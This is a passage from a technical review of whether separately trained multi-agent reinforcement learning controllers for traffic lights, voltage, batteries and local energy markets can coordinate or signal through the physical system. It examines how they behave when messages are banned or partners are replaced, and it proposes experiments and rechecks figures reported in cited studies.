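No study described here directly tests for signaling through traffic. A suitable test could place West and East from the earlier examples 300 meters apart, with East's detectors covering only the last 50 meters of road. Groups of cars would appear at random times on a side street that only West can observe, and overall demand would vary enough that no fixed delay between the lights works well. Both controllers would have memory and a shared reward, but no data link.

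The experiment would have three parts:

1. Train several pairs with a data link and several without one. If the link doesn't improve performance, West has no information worth signaling, and the road layout or demand needs to change.
2. Take the trained pairs without a link and find moments when the cars in East's view are the same, but earlier arrivals suggest that West's light is green in one case and red in the other. If East responds only to the demand it observes, it should choose the same phase in both cases. If it holds its green longer when West's is probably green, it is reading West's phase from the traffic.
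3. Apply the retraining test from the previous section, with new copies of West and recordings of East's green times. If the original West releases a small group of cars before a crowd and the new copies don't, East's response helped to produce that behavior. As before, a further check would have to rule out that East was only responding to a longer queue.

The experiment would require 60 training runs, 20 each for the linked pairs, the unlinked pairs and the retrained copies of West. Kwesiga and colleagues needed about 60 hours to train their seven controllers in Vissim. At that rate, 60 runs would take about 150 days on one computer. Controllers for two intersections should train faster than controllers for seven, and CityFlow, the simulator used for the CoordLight and HALight results, is designed for speed. Researchers could also do the runs in parallel, so computing time should not prevent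 the experiment.

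## Simulated controllers of voltage, microgrids and local energy markets

Every inverter and battery on a distribution line shifts the voltage at the others, whereas a traffic signal affects the next one only through the cars it releases. Engineers can calculate the size of the voltage shift in advance, so they can estimate how much one controller could infer about another from a voltage reading.

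### How one inverter changes its neighbors' voltages

Liu and colleagues, whose battery controllers each train on data from one smart meter, give the standard relation between the voltages at the two ends of a line:

Vₘ² − Vₙ² = 2(RP + XQ) − (P² + Q²)(R² + X²)/Vₘ²

*P* and *Q* are the active and reactive power flowing from node *m* to node *n*, and *R* and *X* are the line's resistance and reactance. In units where the rated voltage is 1, the last term is usually very small, and the left side is close to 2(*Vₘ* − *Vₙ*). The relation then simplifies to *Vₘ* − *Vₙ* ≈ *RP* + *XQ*. Adding up these drops along every route from the substation gives the linearized sensitivity relation for a branching network:

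vᵢ ≈ v₀ + Σⱼ (Rᵢⱼpⱼ + Xᵢⱼqⱼ)

Here *v*₀ is the substation voltage, and *pⱼ* and *qⱼ* are the net real and reactive power that node *j* feeds into the network. *Rᵢⱼ* and *Xᵢⱼ* are the total resistance and reactance of the lines that the routes from the substation to *i* and to *j* share. If an inverter at *j* raises its reactive power by Δ*q*, the voltage at *i* rises by about *Xᵢⱼ*Δ*q*.

Suppose three nodes, A, B and C, lie in that order along one line from the substation, and each section has a reactance of 0.05. If the inverter at B feeds in 0.2 more units of reactive power, the voltage rises by 1% at A, which shares one section with B, and by 2% at both B and C, because the route to C includes the whole route to B. In this approximation, the effect weakens toward the substation and stays the same beyond the inverter.

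So C's meter easily registers the voltage change B causes, but the change is hard to attribute to B's inverter. If a factory next to B switches off motors that were drawing 0.2 units of reactive power, C's voltage rises by the same 2%, so a more accurate meter at C would not help. Only the timing of the two events, or a pattern over several steps, could distinguish them.

Chen and Gündüz's formula gives a rough estimate of the rate. Suppose B's deliberate variations move C's voltage with a standard deviation of 1%, while load changes that C can't predict move it with a standard deviation of 2% and are independent from step to step. The signal then has a quarter of the noise's power, and C could receive at most about 0.16 bits per step, or about one bit every six steps.

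### Early benchmarks with shared data

The 2021 benchmark by Wang and colleagues gave researchers a common test for learned voltage controllers, with three networks built from public data and seven learning algorithms to compare. In the benchmark, the network owner shares each region's measurements with all the inverters in that region, so signaling could convey private information almost exclusively between inverters in different regions.

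There would be some reason to signal across those borders, because the shared reward averages over every node in the network:

r = −(1/N) Σ l(vᵢ) − α·(average reactive power used)

*N* is the number of nodes, *l* is a penalty for voltage deviations, and *α* sets the weight of the reactive power. An inverter gains if its actions help inverters in another region hold their voltages. How heavily a small signal is penalized depends partly on the shape of *l*. If *l* is nearly flat within the permitted 5%, a signal that shifts the voltage by 1% would incur little penalty apart from that for the reactive power it needs, but if *l* rises steeply from the reference value, it would discourage such a signal.

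*PowerNet*, another design from 2021, trains controllers that adjust the voltage references of generators in a microgrid and lets neighboring controllers exchange learned messages. In simulation, it performed better than independent learners without messages. Like Vanneste and colleagues' experiment with two intersections, this comparison doesn't show whether the independent learners signaled at all.

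### Batteries trained apart

The 2025 study by Liu and colleagues examined how controllers that never trained together behave when they share a line. They placed three batteries, each with a maximum power of 60 kW, on a standard test model of a European low-voltage network. Each controller learned alone to keep the voltage at its own node between 95% and 105% of the rated value, using load data at 15-minute intervals.

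Each of the three controllers reduced the number of voltage violations when it ran alone. It tended to discharge its battery when the voltage was low and recharge it when there was room. When all three ran together, they charged at the same time and pulled the voltage below the 95% limit.

Suppose the voltage is 3% too high, and each of three batteries has learned to charge just enough to lower it by 3%. Together they lower it by 9%, which leaves it 6% too low. If each lowered it by 1% instead, the voltage would end up at the reference value.

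Liu and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, each controller sends its neighbors its intended action and its estimate of the voltage, and an optimizer finds the smallest changes to the planned actions that keep the estimated voltages within limits. The method greatly reduced violations with three batteries. With six batteries, where each controller exchanged data only with its neighbors, it failed when the controllers could use their full range of actions.

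The other remedy multiplies every action by a fixed factor. With six batteries, factors below about 0.4 kept the voltage within limits. With three, factors above about 0.5 worked, while smaller ones left the batteries too little power. These results contradict Liu and colleagues' summary, which recommends a larger factor for more batteries. They note that a fixed factor requires no data exchange during operation, but their procedure applies the factor first and then runs the exchange, so the factor alone may not explain the success with six batteries.

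The fixed factor suggests that joint training might teach controllers to act less strongly instead of teaching them to signal, because controllers that learn in the same simulator are all penalized when their combined actions overshoot. Once trained, none of them needs information about what the others are doing. They would still be coupled, because the right strength depends on how many partners there are and how strongly they act. A partner replacement test would therefore show a loss even without signaling.

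If one of the three batteries is full, the controllers of the other two could in principle detect that the voltage has fallen less than usual and charge more. But a controller that charges more while the voltage stays high would do the same without inferring anything about the full battery.

The study also shows how easily a neighbor's actions can distort a controller's estimate of the impedance of the rest of the grid. Each controller calculates this estimate by dividing the change in its voltage by the change in its current between two readings. Suppose the true impedance is 0.1 Ω and the household draws 1 ampere more, which lowers the voltage by 0.1 V. If a neighbor's battery starts charging in the same interval and lowers the voltage by another 0.9 V, the estimate is 1 Ω, ten times too high, because the calculation attributes the whole drop to the household's own current.

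Voltages predicted from these estimates were sometimes far off. Liu and colleagues reduced the errors to about ±4% with fitted curves, and to about ±2% with a neural network. An error of 2% is still as large as the shift in the example of A, B and C. A controller that had to subtract the expected voltage to isolate a neighbor's contribution would struggle with these predictions, although a controller trained to do this might do better.

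### A local market with published indicators

The strongest claim of learned coordination without messages comes from a study of an energy market. *Harnessing Implicit Cooperation* (Salazar-Peña, Tabares and González-Mancera, 2026) reports that agents that learned separately performed almost as well as a central controller by responding to traces in their shared environment, a mechanism the paper calls stigmergy.

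The simulation has eight agents on the IEEE 34-node test feeder, a standard model of a distribution network. The agents are a small factory, a hospital, a university campus, a shopping mall, a residential complex, an apartment building, a solar farm and a parking lot with solar generation. Their capacities range from 75 to 180 kW, and each has a battery. Their needs are complementary. For example, the solar farm has a surplus at midday, while the mall needs most of its power in the afternoon and evening.

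An episode lasts one day, divided into 24 hourly trading periods. In each period, an agent decides whether to buy or sell, how much, at what price, and which partner it prefers. According to *MARLEM* (Salazar-Peña, Tabares and González-Mancera, 2026), a companion paper on the simulator, the market first pairs agents that chose each other, then matches the remaining orders by price, and settles whatever is left with the grid operator. The operator pays less for energy than it charges, so two agents can both gain by trading with each other.

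Each agent observes 42 numbers:

- Sixteen describe its own situation, such as its generation, demand, battery charge and profit.
- Another 16 describe the market as a whole, including the time of day, the last price, the volume traded and the grid balance.
- The last ten are performance indicators for the whole system, such as congestion, price volatility and the imbalance between supply and demand.

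The ten indicators are the "stigmergic signals" mentioned in the claim. After every trading period, a central module calculates them from all the trades, the agents' states and the condition of the grid, then adds them to every agent's observations.

The module also uses the indicators to calculate each agent's reward:

Rᵢ = Bᵢ(1 + F·Cᵢ) − Dᵢ − Uᵢ

*Bᵢ* is a base reward for the agent's own performance. *F* is a cooperation factor that rises with the health of the whole system, and *Cᵢ* measures how much agent *i* contributed to it. *Dᵢ* penalizes trading with the grid operator, and *Uᵢ* penalizes unmet demand. An agent with a base reward of 100 and a contribution of 0.5 would receive 140 before penalties if *F* were 0.8, but 110 if *F* were 0.2.

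The base reward includes a payment for buying when the grid has a surplus and selling when it has a deficit, and *Cᵢ* adds a further reward for reducing the imbalance. An agent therefore has a direct reason to balance the grid, whether or not any other agent observes the result and responds.

### Nine ways of training the agents

Salazar-Peña and colleagues compared the three usual training arrangements: central control, central training with decentralized execution, and separate learning. Agents that learn separately still train jointly, because they share one simulated market.

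They combined each arrangement with three learning algorithms. PPO limits how far a policy can change in one update. APPO is a version of PPO that collects experience in parallel and corrects for data from slightly outdated policies. SAC rewards an agent for varying its actions, which encourages exploration. The table gives the mean reward per episode.

| Algorithm | Central control | Hybrid | Separate |
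|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,099 | 3,005 | 2,743 |
| APPO | 3,144 | 3,097 | 2,998 |
| SAC | 3,140 | 3,158 | 55 |

Separate agents performed almost as well as central control when trained with APPO, but failed almost completely with SAC. Salazar-Peña and colleagues attribute the failure to every agent exploring at random while the others tried to learn from its behavior. The indicators may have helped, but they were not enough to make separate learning work with every algorithm.

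Hybrid training with SAC earned the highest mean reward, slightly above the best result for central control. Central control should be the upper limit, because one policy with all the information can do anything that eight separate policies can. Differences this small therefore probably reflect how well each training run went as well as the value of the information.

Salazar-Peña and colleagues selected one algorithm for each arrangement for the physical and economic results. A balance of zero means local supply equals local demand, and a negative balance means the community imports energy. The third row gives a typical distance from zero, calculated from the first two rows as the square root of the squared mean plus the squared standard deviation.

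| | Central (APPO) | Hybrid (SAC) | Separate (APPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean grid balance (kWh) | −4.5 | +46.5 | −58.0 |
| Standard deviation (kWh) | 57.4 | 93.5 | 39.1 |
| Typical distance from zero (kWh) | 58 | 104 | 70 |
| Share of energy traded locally | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Average price | 110.7 | 118.8 | 253.9 |

The separate agents had the steadiest balance, but it held around a deficit. Salazar-Peña and colleagues argue that a grid operator can easily plan for a predictable import. The separate agents' balance was further from zero than central control's and closer than the hybrid's.

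The separate agents also used their batteries much less, with 9.0% of the available flexible energy going to local trades, compared with 23.3% under central control. Salazar-Peña and colleagues suggest that the separate agents kept their batteries charged for security. A community that uses its batteries little and imports the shortfall could have a fairly steady balance without much coordination among its members.

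Prices more than doubled under separate training. (The paper gives them in dollars per kilowatt-hour, but dollars per megawatt-hour, the unit of some of its other prices, is far more plausible.) The separate agents still had the highest "social welfare", at about 44,500 compared with 33,000 under central control. This indicator is the sum of each trade's price times its quantity, so it measures the value of sales, which rises with the price even if nobody is better off. Salazar-Peña and colleagues acknowledge that high prices inflated the figure, but they don't discuss the effect on the cooperation factor *F*, which has social welfare as one of its inputs. Agents could therefore have received a larger bonus partly because energy was expensive.

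### Checking the reported gains

The abstract reports that the separate agents achieved a "coordination score" of 91.7% relative to central control, a gap of 8.3%. Elsewhere Salazar-Peña and colleagues put the gap at about 1%. The different figures come from different comparisons of rewards:

- The highest reward of the separate agents was 3,243.5, and that of central control was 3,272.1, a gap of 0.9%.
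- The mean rewards with APPO were 2,998.0 and 3,143.9, a gap of 4.6%.
- The separate agents' mean is 8.4% below central control's highest reward. This nearly matches the reported 8.3%, but it compares a mean with a maximum.

The comparison of means is the fairest of these. None of these comparisons uses the coordination score, which Salazar-Peña and colleagues define as 1 minus the normalized imbalance between supply and demand. They report a score of 0.9 for central control and 0.7 for the separate agents, about a fifth lower.

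The abstract also states that separate training reduced the variance of the grid balance by 31% compared with hybrid training. The standard deviation under separate training was 39.1 kWh, which is 32% below central control's 57.4 kWh and 58% below the hybrid's 93.5 kWh. The reported 31% appears to be the reduction in standard deviation compared with central control. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so it would fall by 54% compared with central control and 83% compared with the hybrid.

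So the abstract understates this advantage, but the comparison with the hybrid has another weakness. The hybrid agents used SAC and the separate agents used APPO, so the difference could come from the algorithm, the training arrangement or both. Salazar-Peña and colleagues attribute the hybrid's instability to agents discharging their batteries at the same moment to meet a deficit, which caused a surplus. Liu and colleagues' batteries behaved in much the same way, but the hybrid agents had trained together. If the explanation is right, joint training doesn't reliably teach agents to moderate their actions.

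Salazar-Peña and colleagues used the same random seed, 42, for all nine configurations to keep conditions identical. They ran ten trials within each configuration, but these were not independent repetitions because the weaker trials periodically copied the better ones. Without several seeds, nobody can tell whether a gap of 1% or 5% would persist, or whether SAC would fail every time with separate agents.

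### Whether the agents needed the indicators

The claim of stigmergy depends on whether the agents coordinated because they observed the ten indicators. An ablation (removing one component, here the indicators, and training again) could test this. The nine configurations differ in training arrangement and algorithm, but every agent receives the indicators in all of them.

The agents could also have done well by learning a timetable, such as charging at midday and selling in the evening, because they observe the time of day and the operator's prices follow the same daily profile in every episode. Two traffic lights can learn a fixed offset in much the same way. Random errors of up to 30% in the forecasts of generation and demand would make a timetable less accurate but not useless.

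Some of the coordination may not require learning. In *MARLEM*, Salazar-Peña and colleagues tested seven agents that made random bids within physical limits. Without batteries, the agents had an average reward of about −61,600 and relied heavily on the grid operator. With batteries assigned to suit complementary patterns of generation and demand, the average reward rose to about +42,900 and the coordination score improved. The agents did not learn, so the improvement came from the equipment. The comparison of nine trained configurations has no random baseline, so it can't show how much learning added.

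Salazar-Peña and colleagues define responsiveness as the correlation between the indicators and the agents' actions, and propose that a high value would confirm that the indicators guide decisions. They report no values for it. Even a high correlation would be weak evidence of that, because the time of day affects both the indicators and the actions.

A better test would keep the same rewards but train some agents without the ten indicators, using several random seeds for each version. It would also have to remove the grid balance and net imports from the market data, since these carry much of the same information. If performance fell, the agents had been using information about the state of the whole system. To find out whether they also signaled, the experimenters could apply the retraining test to one agent, such as the solar farm, while the others received recorded indicators that it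 could not affect.

Although the agents in this market are described as working "without explicit communication", a messaging ban could still disrupt it, depending on what the ban covers. Banning only direct exchanges between agents would change nothing, but banning all incoming data would remove the indicators, prices and traded volumes. Banning outgoing data would also stop the agents from submitting bids, which the market needs to operate. Salazar-Peña and colleagues recommend that operators maintain a reliable broadcast channel for the indicators, and leave the effects of delayed, lost or falsified signals to future work.

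These agents also could not coordinate through the electrical network, because they do not observe voltage or frequency and the simulation does not model the physics of either. The "environmental trace" that Salazar-Peña and colleagues describe is a number that a central module calculates and publishes. Neither it nor the digital pheromone of Xu and colleagues is evidence that agents can coordinate through the physical system they control.

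### Reading one neighbor from a shared number

State reading in a grid would be most convincing if a controller inferred something private about a particular neighbor, such as the charge of its battery. In their literature review, Salazar-Peña and colleagues cite earlier work for the idea that an agent might infer from a sharp price rise that a neighbor is discharging its battery, and hold back its own energy in response. They didn't test this in their experiments.

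The example is also ambiguous. A discharging battery adds supply, which would normally lower the price. A high price may well prompt a neighbor to discharge, but it gives every agent with a charged battery the same incentive, so an observer can infer little about any one of them from the price. An agent could hold back its energy after price rises because this increased its reward in training.

An agent can more plausibly infer what one neighbor is doing when few agents could have caused a change. At midday in the eight-agent market, the solar farm and the parking lot supply much of the local generation. If the grid balance fell well below its usual level under a clear sky, an agent could reasonably suspect that one of these two was charging its battery or had a fault. At six in the evening, when the factory, the mall and the residential buildings all draw power, the same fall could have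 many causes.

An experimenter could test this by disabling the solar farm's battery on randomly chosen days. Another agent's observations would have to reveal the fault better than chance, and its actions would have to change on those days even when its own demand, its battery charge and the time were the same. To rule out that the agent was responding only to the general shortage, the experimenter would also need a comparison, such as an equal shortage created by raising the mall's demand. If the agent responded identically to both shortages, it was responding to the overall balance of supply and demand rather than to the solar farm's fault.

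Liu and colleagues and Salazar-Peña and colleagues report results from simulations and no trials on a working grid. Salazar-Peña and colleagues plan to connect their agents to hardware and a real-time model of the 34-node feeder, which would add the voltage and frequency behavior missing from the current simulation.

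## What happens when messages stop or a partner changes

A messaging ban changes the data that reach the controllers, a software update changes one of the controllers, and a road closure changes the plant. These events should affect coupling that runs through the plant differently from coupling that relies on messages. The table gives the theoretical predictions for five cases.

| Change | Coupling through the plant | Coupling through messages |
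|---|---|---|
| Messages blocked after training | Survives | Fails |
| No messages during training | Can develop | Cannot develop |
| Learning continues under the ban | Can grow or weaken | Cannot recover |
| One controller replaced or updated | Can fail | Can fail |
| Plant altered | Can fail | Usually survives |

Experiments that measure only travel time or cost test these predictions indirectly, because a controller can still respond to its own queue or voltage after the coupling fails.

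### Blocking messages after training

A trained controller chooses its action *a* from its own sensor readings *o* and any messages *m*, following a policy π(*a* | *o*, *m*). Banning messages after training replaces each one with a blank but doesn't change the policy. If the policy ignores *m*, the same readings still lead to the same actions, and the traffic and power networks respond as before, producing the same next readings. Coupling that runs only through these physical networks is therefore unchanged, whether it is state reading or implicit signaling.

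When messages stop, a policy that relied on them has to act on an empty input. Suppose East learned to extend its green whenever the data link showed that West was green. If the link is cut, East may receive a zero. If zero is also the code for red, East stops extending its green, even when West is green.

When policies use both inputs, a problem with one can disrupt responses to the other. If East times its greens badly, cars back up toward West, and both controllers face queues that were rare in training, so their responses to the plant may fail too. Controllers that trained with a good link may also have no plant coupling to fall back on, as Doyle's objection implies.

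*Planning Not to Talk* (2022) proposes total correlation as a measure of how well a team's policy would withstand the loss of messages. For two agents it is

T = H(X₁) + H(X₂) − H(X₁, X₂)

where *H* is uncertainty in bits and *X*₁ and *X*₂ are the agents' behavior. If two lights are each green half the time and always match, *T* is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. If they switch independently, *T* is zero. In the paper's method, an agent that loses contact imagines its teammates' states and actions, using the agreed joint policy and a model of the environment. This works better when the agents' behavior depends less on one another. On a road, however, the cars link neighboring intersections even without messages, so a high total correlation could overstate how much the controllers need the data link.

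### Message loss in games, traffic and grids

Policies that rely on messages can fail completely when messages are lost. *Succinct and Robust Multi-Agent Communication With Temporal Message Control* (2020) tested several methods in four StarCraft battles, replacing lost messages with zeros. Under heavy loss, two of the methods won no games in any battle. Training with some message loss helped only when the loss at run time was similar. In one battle, agents trained with light loss won 60% of games under light loss but 2% under heavy loss.

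*MARLAS* (2022) separates the effects of messages and sensing in a simulation of robots that take measurements together. Partway through the task, the robots lost their data link. Those that could still estimate their neighbors' positions by sensing performed almost as well as robots with full communication, while those that lost both did poorly. This fits the theory, but the robots had an engineered method for tracking specific neighbors, and a queue or a voltage gives a controller far less specific information about its partner.

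Hu and colleagues also delayed messages between their HALight traffic signal controllers by up to five steps (50 seconds), or sent them only every fifth step. As with the lost messages described earlier, average travel time changed by less than about 0.6 seconds, but messages had little value in this setting to begin with.

*Multi-agent Bayesian Deep Reinforcement Learning for Microgrid Energy Management under Communication Failures* (2021) notes that most earlier research on grids assumed perfect communication. One exception is *Consensus Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Volt-VAR Control in Power Distribution Networks* (2020), which simulated voltage controllers on networks with 34 and 123 nodes. Links failed at random for an average of five time steps, which affected long-term performance much less than short-term performance. But data can take another route if the remaining links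 still connect all the agents, which a ban on messages would not allow.

Ding and Pournaras argue more generally that decentralized learners should degrade gracefully when links or controllers fail, because their policies never depended on complete information about the system, but the paper has no experiments. They also call communication a bottleneck for learning itself, since agents without a central trainer use it to align their updates. The StarCraft results suggest, however, that agents that act separately can still fail badly if they learned to depend on messages. Ding and Pournaras call for benchmarks with communication failures, failed controllers and malicious attacks.

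### When the needed information is hidden

In *Reinforcement Learning of Communication in a Mesh of Small Language Models*, Turkcan (2026) withheld messages from trained models with 0.8 to 4 billion parameters in several tasks, including traffic control. Turkcan calls a task "observed" if the acting agent can observe the information it needs for its decision, and "hidden" if it cannot. Messages should help in hidden tasks when another agent has that information and can send it.

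| Task | Type | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| School math, 0.8-billion model (accuracy) | Hidden | 65.5% | 70.5% |
| Competition math, 3-billion model (accuracy) | Hidden | 59.0% | 72.2% |
| Pursuit on a grid (captures per episode) | Observed | 1.16 | 1.12 |
| Traffic, ten severe scenarios (delay per person, seconds) | Hidden | 370 to 387 | 350 to 363 |

In the math tasks, 32 copies of a model vote on an answer. The most confident copy sends a hint, and less confident copies can revise their answers. Removing the messages also removes the revisions, so the hint may not account for the whole gain. In two other tasks, synchronization and foraging, scores with and without messages differed by no more than one standard error.

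The traffic simulation has 16 intersections in a square grid with 200-meter blocks, and each controller observes only its own intersection. When something blocks a road, cars stop reaching the next intersection downstream, and its controller sends a warning. Controllers upstream can then reduce the green time toward the blockage.

In the ten severe scenarios, messages cut the delay by an average of 23.6 seconds per person, or about 6%, with a standard error of 6.7 seconds. Messages had already reduced the delay by 48.2 seconds for an engineered controller in these scenarios. Over all 70 scenarios, they reduced the engineered controller's delay by only 2.1 seconds, which implies that they increased it by an average of about 5.6 seconds in the other 60. For the largest language model, messages cut the delay by 11.4 seconds over all 70 scenarios, but the standard error was 6.9 seconds, so even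 that gain is uncertain.

Information helps only if the controller responds to it well. In a separate test with single incidents, an engineered controller that received the true place and time of each incident had an average delay of 124.5 seconds, compared with 118.1 seconds for a controller that received no messages.

The experiment measures how much these models depended on messages. They learned by imitating an engineered controller that had messages, so they had little need to learn to detect a blockage from the traffic. A 200-meter lane holds about 28 stationary cars at 7 meters each. If seven more cars enter an empty lane each minute than leave it, the lane fills in four minutes and cars at the upstream intersection can no longer move into it. The blockages in the 70 scenarios lasted 25 minutes, so the queue would eventually reveal them without any signaling between controllers, but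 later than a message would.

### Training without messages

Banning messages at deployment does not affect controllers that never had them, such as Grupen and colleagues' pursuers. The open questions are how well these controllers perform and whether the lack of messages makes them more likely to signal through the plant.

The HALight study shows that the performance lost without messages can depend heavily on the training method. In its larger network, with heavy traffic and 40% of lanes missing detector data, travel time averaged 314.3 seconds under HALight and 333.0 under fixed timing. Controllers with the same kind of memory and the same one-by-one policy updates as HALight, but no messages, averaged 391.5 seconds. The message-free controllers discussed earlier, which update independently, averaged 317.0 seconds.

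Training without messages made results 77 seconds worse with sequential updates and less than 3 seconds worse with independent updates. Both methods used the same detector data, so the larger loss probably reflects unstable learning. Hu and colleagues suggest that missing readings make each policy uncertain and that sequential updates pass this uncertainty on. When all the detectors worked, the 77-second loss shrank to less than 1 second.

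A ban during training could still increase the reward for signaling. Let *V* be the delay that the network would save if East had West's private information. Suppose East already gets a fraction *f* of this saving from messages, its own detectors and West's ordinary behavior, and that a signal would supply the rest at a cost *c* in extra delay. The net gain from signaling is

G = (1 − f)V − c

Suppose *V* is 60 vehicle-minutes and *c* is 10. With a perfect link, *f* is 1, so signaling brings no benefit and adds 10 vehicle-minutes of delay. Without the link, signaling saves a net 20 vehicle-minutes if local feedback supplies half the benefit, but adds 4 if local feedback supplies 90%. The ban therefore removes one reason not to signal, but signaling is worthwhile only where the benefit that local feedback doesn't supply is greater than *c*.

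The traffic results mostly support the counterargument that local feedback is enough. Messages saved less than 3 seconds over the better message-free controllers in the HALight study, and 2.1 seconds for Turkcan's engineered controller across all 70 scenarios. But the gaps could also be small because the message-free controllers were already getting the information through the physical system they control.

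In contrast, Vanneste and colleagues found that a pair of intersections trained without messages performed worse than a pair trained with them. Wittner also reports that teams in which every agent can message every other consistently outperform teams without communication. But researchers often choose such tasks because communication matters in them, so the results are a poor guide to ordinary traffic.

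The counterargument is therefore stronger for everyday control of queues and voltage. The incentive to signal should be greatest where one controller has early evidence of a rare, serious event and the others have poor sensors, as with the blocked roads. But rare events provide a weak training signal, because the controllers learn mostly from ordinary traffic. Even where *G* is positive, training could miss a useful code if neither controller gains by changing alone, as in Witsenhausen's problem.

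### Learning under a ban

If learning continues after messages stop, the controllers may learn substitutes for them. *From Explicit Communication to Tacit Cooperation* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to testing this. Its agents share information at the start of training, and each learns to reconstruct that information from its own history. The algorithm mixes the real information with the reconstruction and gradually reduces the proportion of real information to zero. In several simulated tasks, agents trained this way matched or nearly matched agents that still received messages, and sometimes outperformed them.

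This supports the idea that agents can replace messages with inferences from what they observe. It is weaker evidence about a sudden ban on messages, because the agents learned to reconstruct the missing information by training against the true values. It also does not show that any agent began acting to inform the others.

Continued adjustment can also lead to a bad outcome. In *Are Multiagent Systems Resilient to Communication Failures?*, Brown, Borowski and Marden (2017) model agents as players in a game. They prove that if one agent loses contact with just one other, the game's equilibria (points where agents that keep adjusting may settle) can become arbitrarily bad for the system, even if the two agents affect each other only weakly. This holds however the agent tries to allow for the missing information, although the structure of a particular problem can limit the harm. The result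 describes the worst case and doesn't establish how often such outcomes would occur.

Learning on real streets would also be slow. The HALight controllers trained for 10,000 episodes of one simulated hour each, which is about 14 months of continuous operation. Controllers that start from a good policy might need less training, but an operator would more likely retrain them in a simulator. Ding and Pournaras suggest that agents reduce the size of their policy updates or switch to cautious behavior when communication becomes unreliable. Either measure would slow the growth of any new coupling.

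Trained agents can sometimes work around a blocked convention without further training. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) tested off-belief agents in Hanabi that often treated a color hint as an instruction to play the card at once. Blocking the immediate play lowered the average score from 24.10 to 22.07. The agents still made many of the plays later, and the share of plays that used an older hint rose from 34% to 66%. Forbidding them to play any card when they knew only its color lowered the score much more, by 5.77 points.

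Fukushima and Puphal also blocked eight common uses of conventions. The losses from blocking them one at a time added up to 0.77 points, while blocking all eight together lowered the score by 1.84, probably because the agents had fewer alternatives. They regard these losses as upper bounds if the agents could retrain. A messaging ban is a harder test because the Hanabi agents still received the hint, while controllers under a ban would need another way to get the information.

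### Partners from separate training

Replacing or updating a controller can break its coupling with the others even when every message still arrives. Researchers study this problem as zero-shot coordination, in which separately trained agents must cooperate the first time they meet. The usual test is cross-play, which swaps partners among many separately trained teams and compares their scores with those from self-play, where agents play with their training partners.

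The loss in cross-play can be almost total. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) reports that one group of Hanabi agents averaged 23.97 points in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. These agents were trained with different random seeds and, in many cases, different network designs. In one case, an agent hinted a color to tell its partner to discard its first card, but the partner took the hint as an instruction to play its second. Another agent scored 23.99 points in self-play and 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed only in the seed. Retraining a controller could therefore reduce performance slightly or almost completely, depending on the method.

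"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination illustrates the problem with a game in which two players score only if they pick the same one of ten levers. Nine levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine, but separately trained agents usually settle on different ones. Other-play randomly relabels equivalent choices during training so that agents cannot rely on arbitrary labels. They then choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one with no equivalent. In Hanabi, relabeling the colors raised the average score of separately trained partners from 2.52 to 15.32, and adding a prediction task raised it to 22.07.

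Conventions based on actions can break in the same way. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) describes a small version of Hanabi in which only one player sees the hand and must signal it through actions. Players learned different conventions across 30 training runs, and those whose conventions differed failed to coordinate.

A partner from another company might also differ in its code. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) tested whether this matters by training agents with several versions of the same method. Pairs from different versions did about as well as pairs that differed only in the random seed. But the study covered one game, and its agents used other-play, which already discourages arbitrary conventions.

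Poor cross-play can have causes other than mismatched conventions. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) studied Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook and deliver meals. They suspected that agents often failed because a new partner led them into situations they had not practiced. To test this, they collected situations from mixed pairs and started further training from them, but still trained each agent only with its own partner.

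| Kitchen layout | Loss in cross-play, ordinary training | Loss with added starting points |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 2 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 0 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 118 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 61 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 104 | 44 |

The losses are measured in points, and self-play scores were roughly 160 to 280. In the three layouts with a large loss, practice in unfamiliar situations removed 40% to 87% of that loss. The agents could already cooperate with unfamiliar partners in Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, which Gessler and colleagues attribute to the small number of strategies that score well.

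### Cross-play on roads and grids

Strong physical feedback also narrows the range of good strategies. In Hanabi, the colors are interchangeable, so two agents can learn to give a hint almost any meaning. But regardless of who trained the controller, a longer green for a waiting queue sends more cars to the next intersection, and feeding in more reactive power raises the voltage. Separately trained controllers should therefore share much of their behavior.

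More detailed codes could still be arbitrary. A small early group of cars might mean a stadium crowd in one training run and a closed lane in another.

Feedback also lets a controller correct its mistakes. If East misreads a group of cars, it detects the growing queue and can clear it in the next cycle. In Hanabi, by contrast, three wrong plays end the game. But feedback can make a mismatch worse, as it did when Liu and colleagues ran their separately trained battery controllers together.

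*Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in Enhancing Resilience of Microgrids under Extreme Weather Events* (2026) simulates failures among five battery controllers that trained together with shared information and then acted separately. The average daily cost was $35.18 with all five working and $37.16 when one failed. When three failed, it was $37.95, about 8% higher than with all five working. The paper credits the remaining controllers' ability to adapt locally with limiting the increase.

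The design makes that explanation unlikely. Each controller observes its own battery's charge, a countdown to the most likely power outage, and data and forecasts for solar output and demand. None of these depends on the other batteries, so the surviving controllers could not detect a failure. The increase was more likely small because other equipment made up the difference.

None of the traffic or grid studies discussed here reports cross-play between jointly trained teams, though the test would need little extra computing. Ten separately trained pairs of West and East would give 90 mixed pairs without further training. If the mixed pairs did worse than the original pairs, researchers could use Gessler and colleagues' method to find out how much of the loss came from unfamiliar traffic.

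### A changed plant

Coordination through the physical system is most vulnerable when that system changes. If roadworks reduce the speed on the 300 meters from West to East from 50 to 30 km/h, cars take 36 seconds instead of 21.6, and an East controller that learned the old delay turns its signal green about 14 seconds too early. A data message reporting West's phase would still be accurate, but East would also have to learn the new travel time to use it well.

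Power networks change in a similar way when operators reroute power. In the earlier example of A, B and C, B's inverter raised C's voltage by 2% because the routes to B and C shared two sections of line. If a switch reconnects C so that the routes share only one section, the same action raises C's voltage by 1%. A controller that learned the old relation would underestimate how strongly B had acted.

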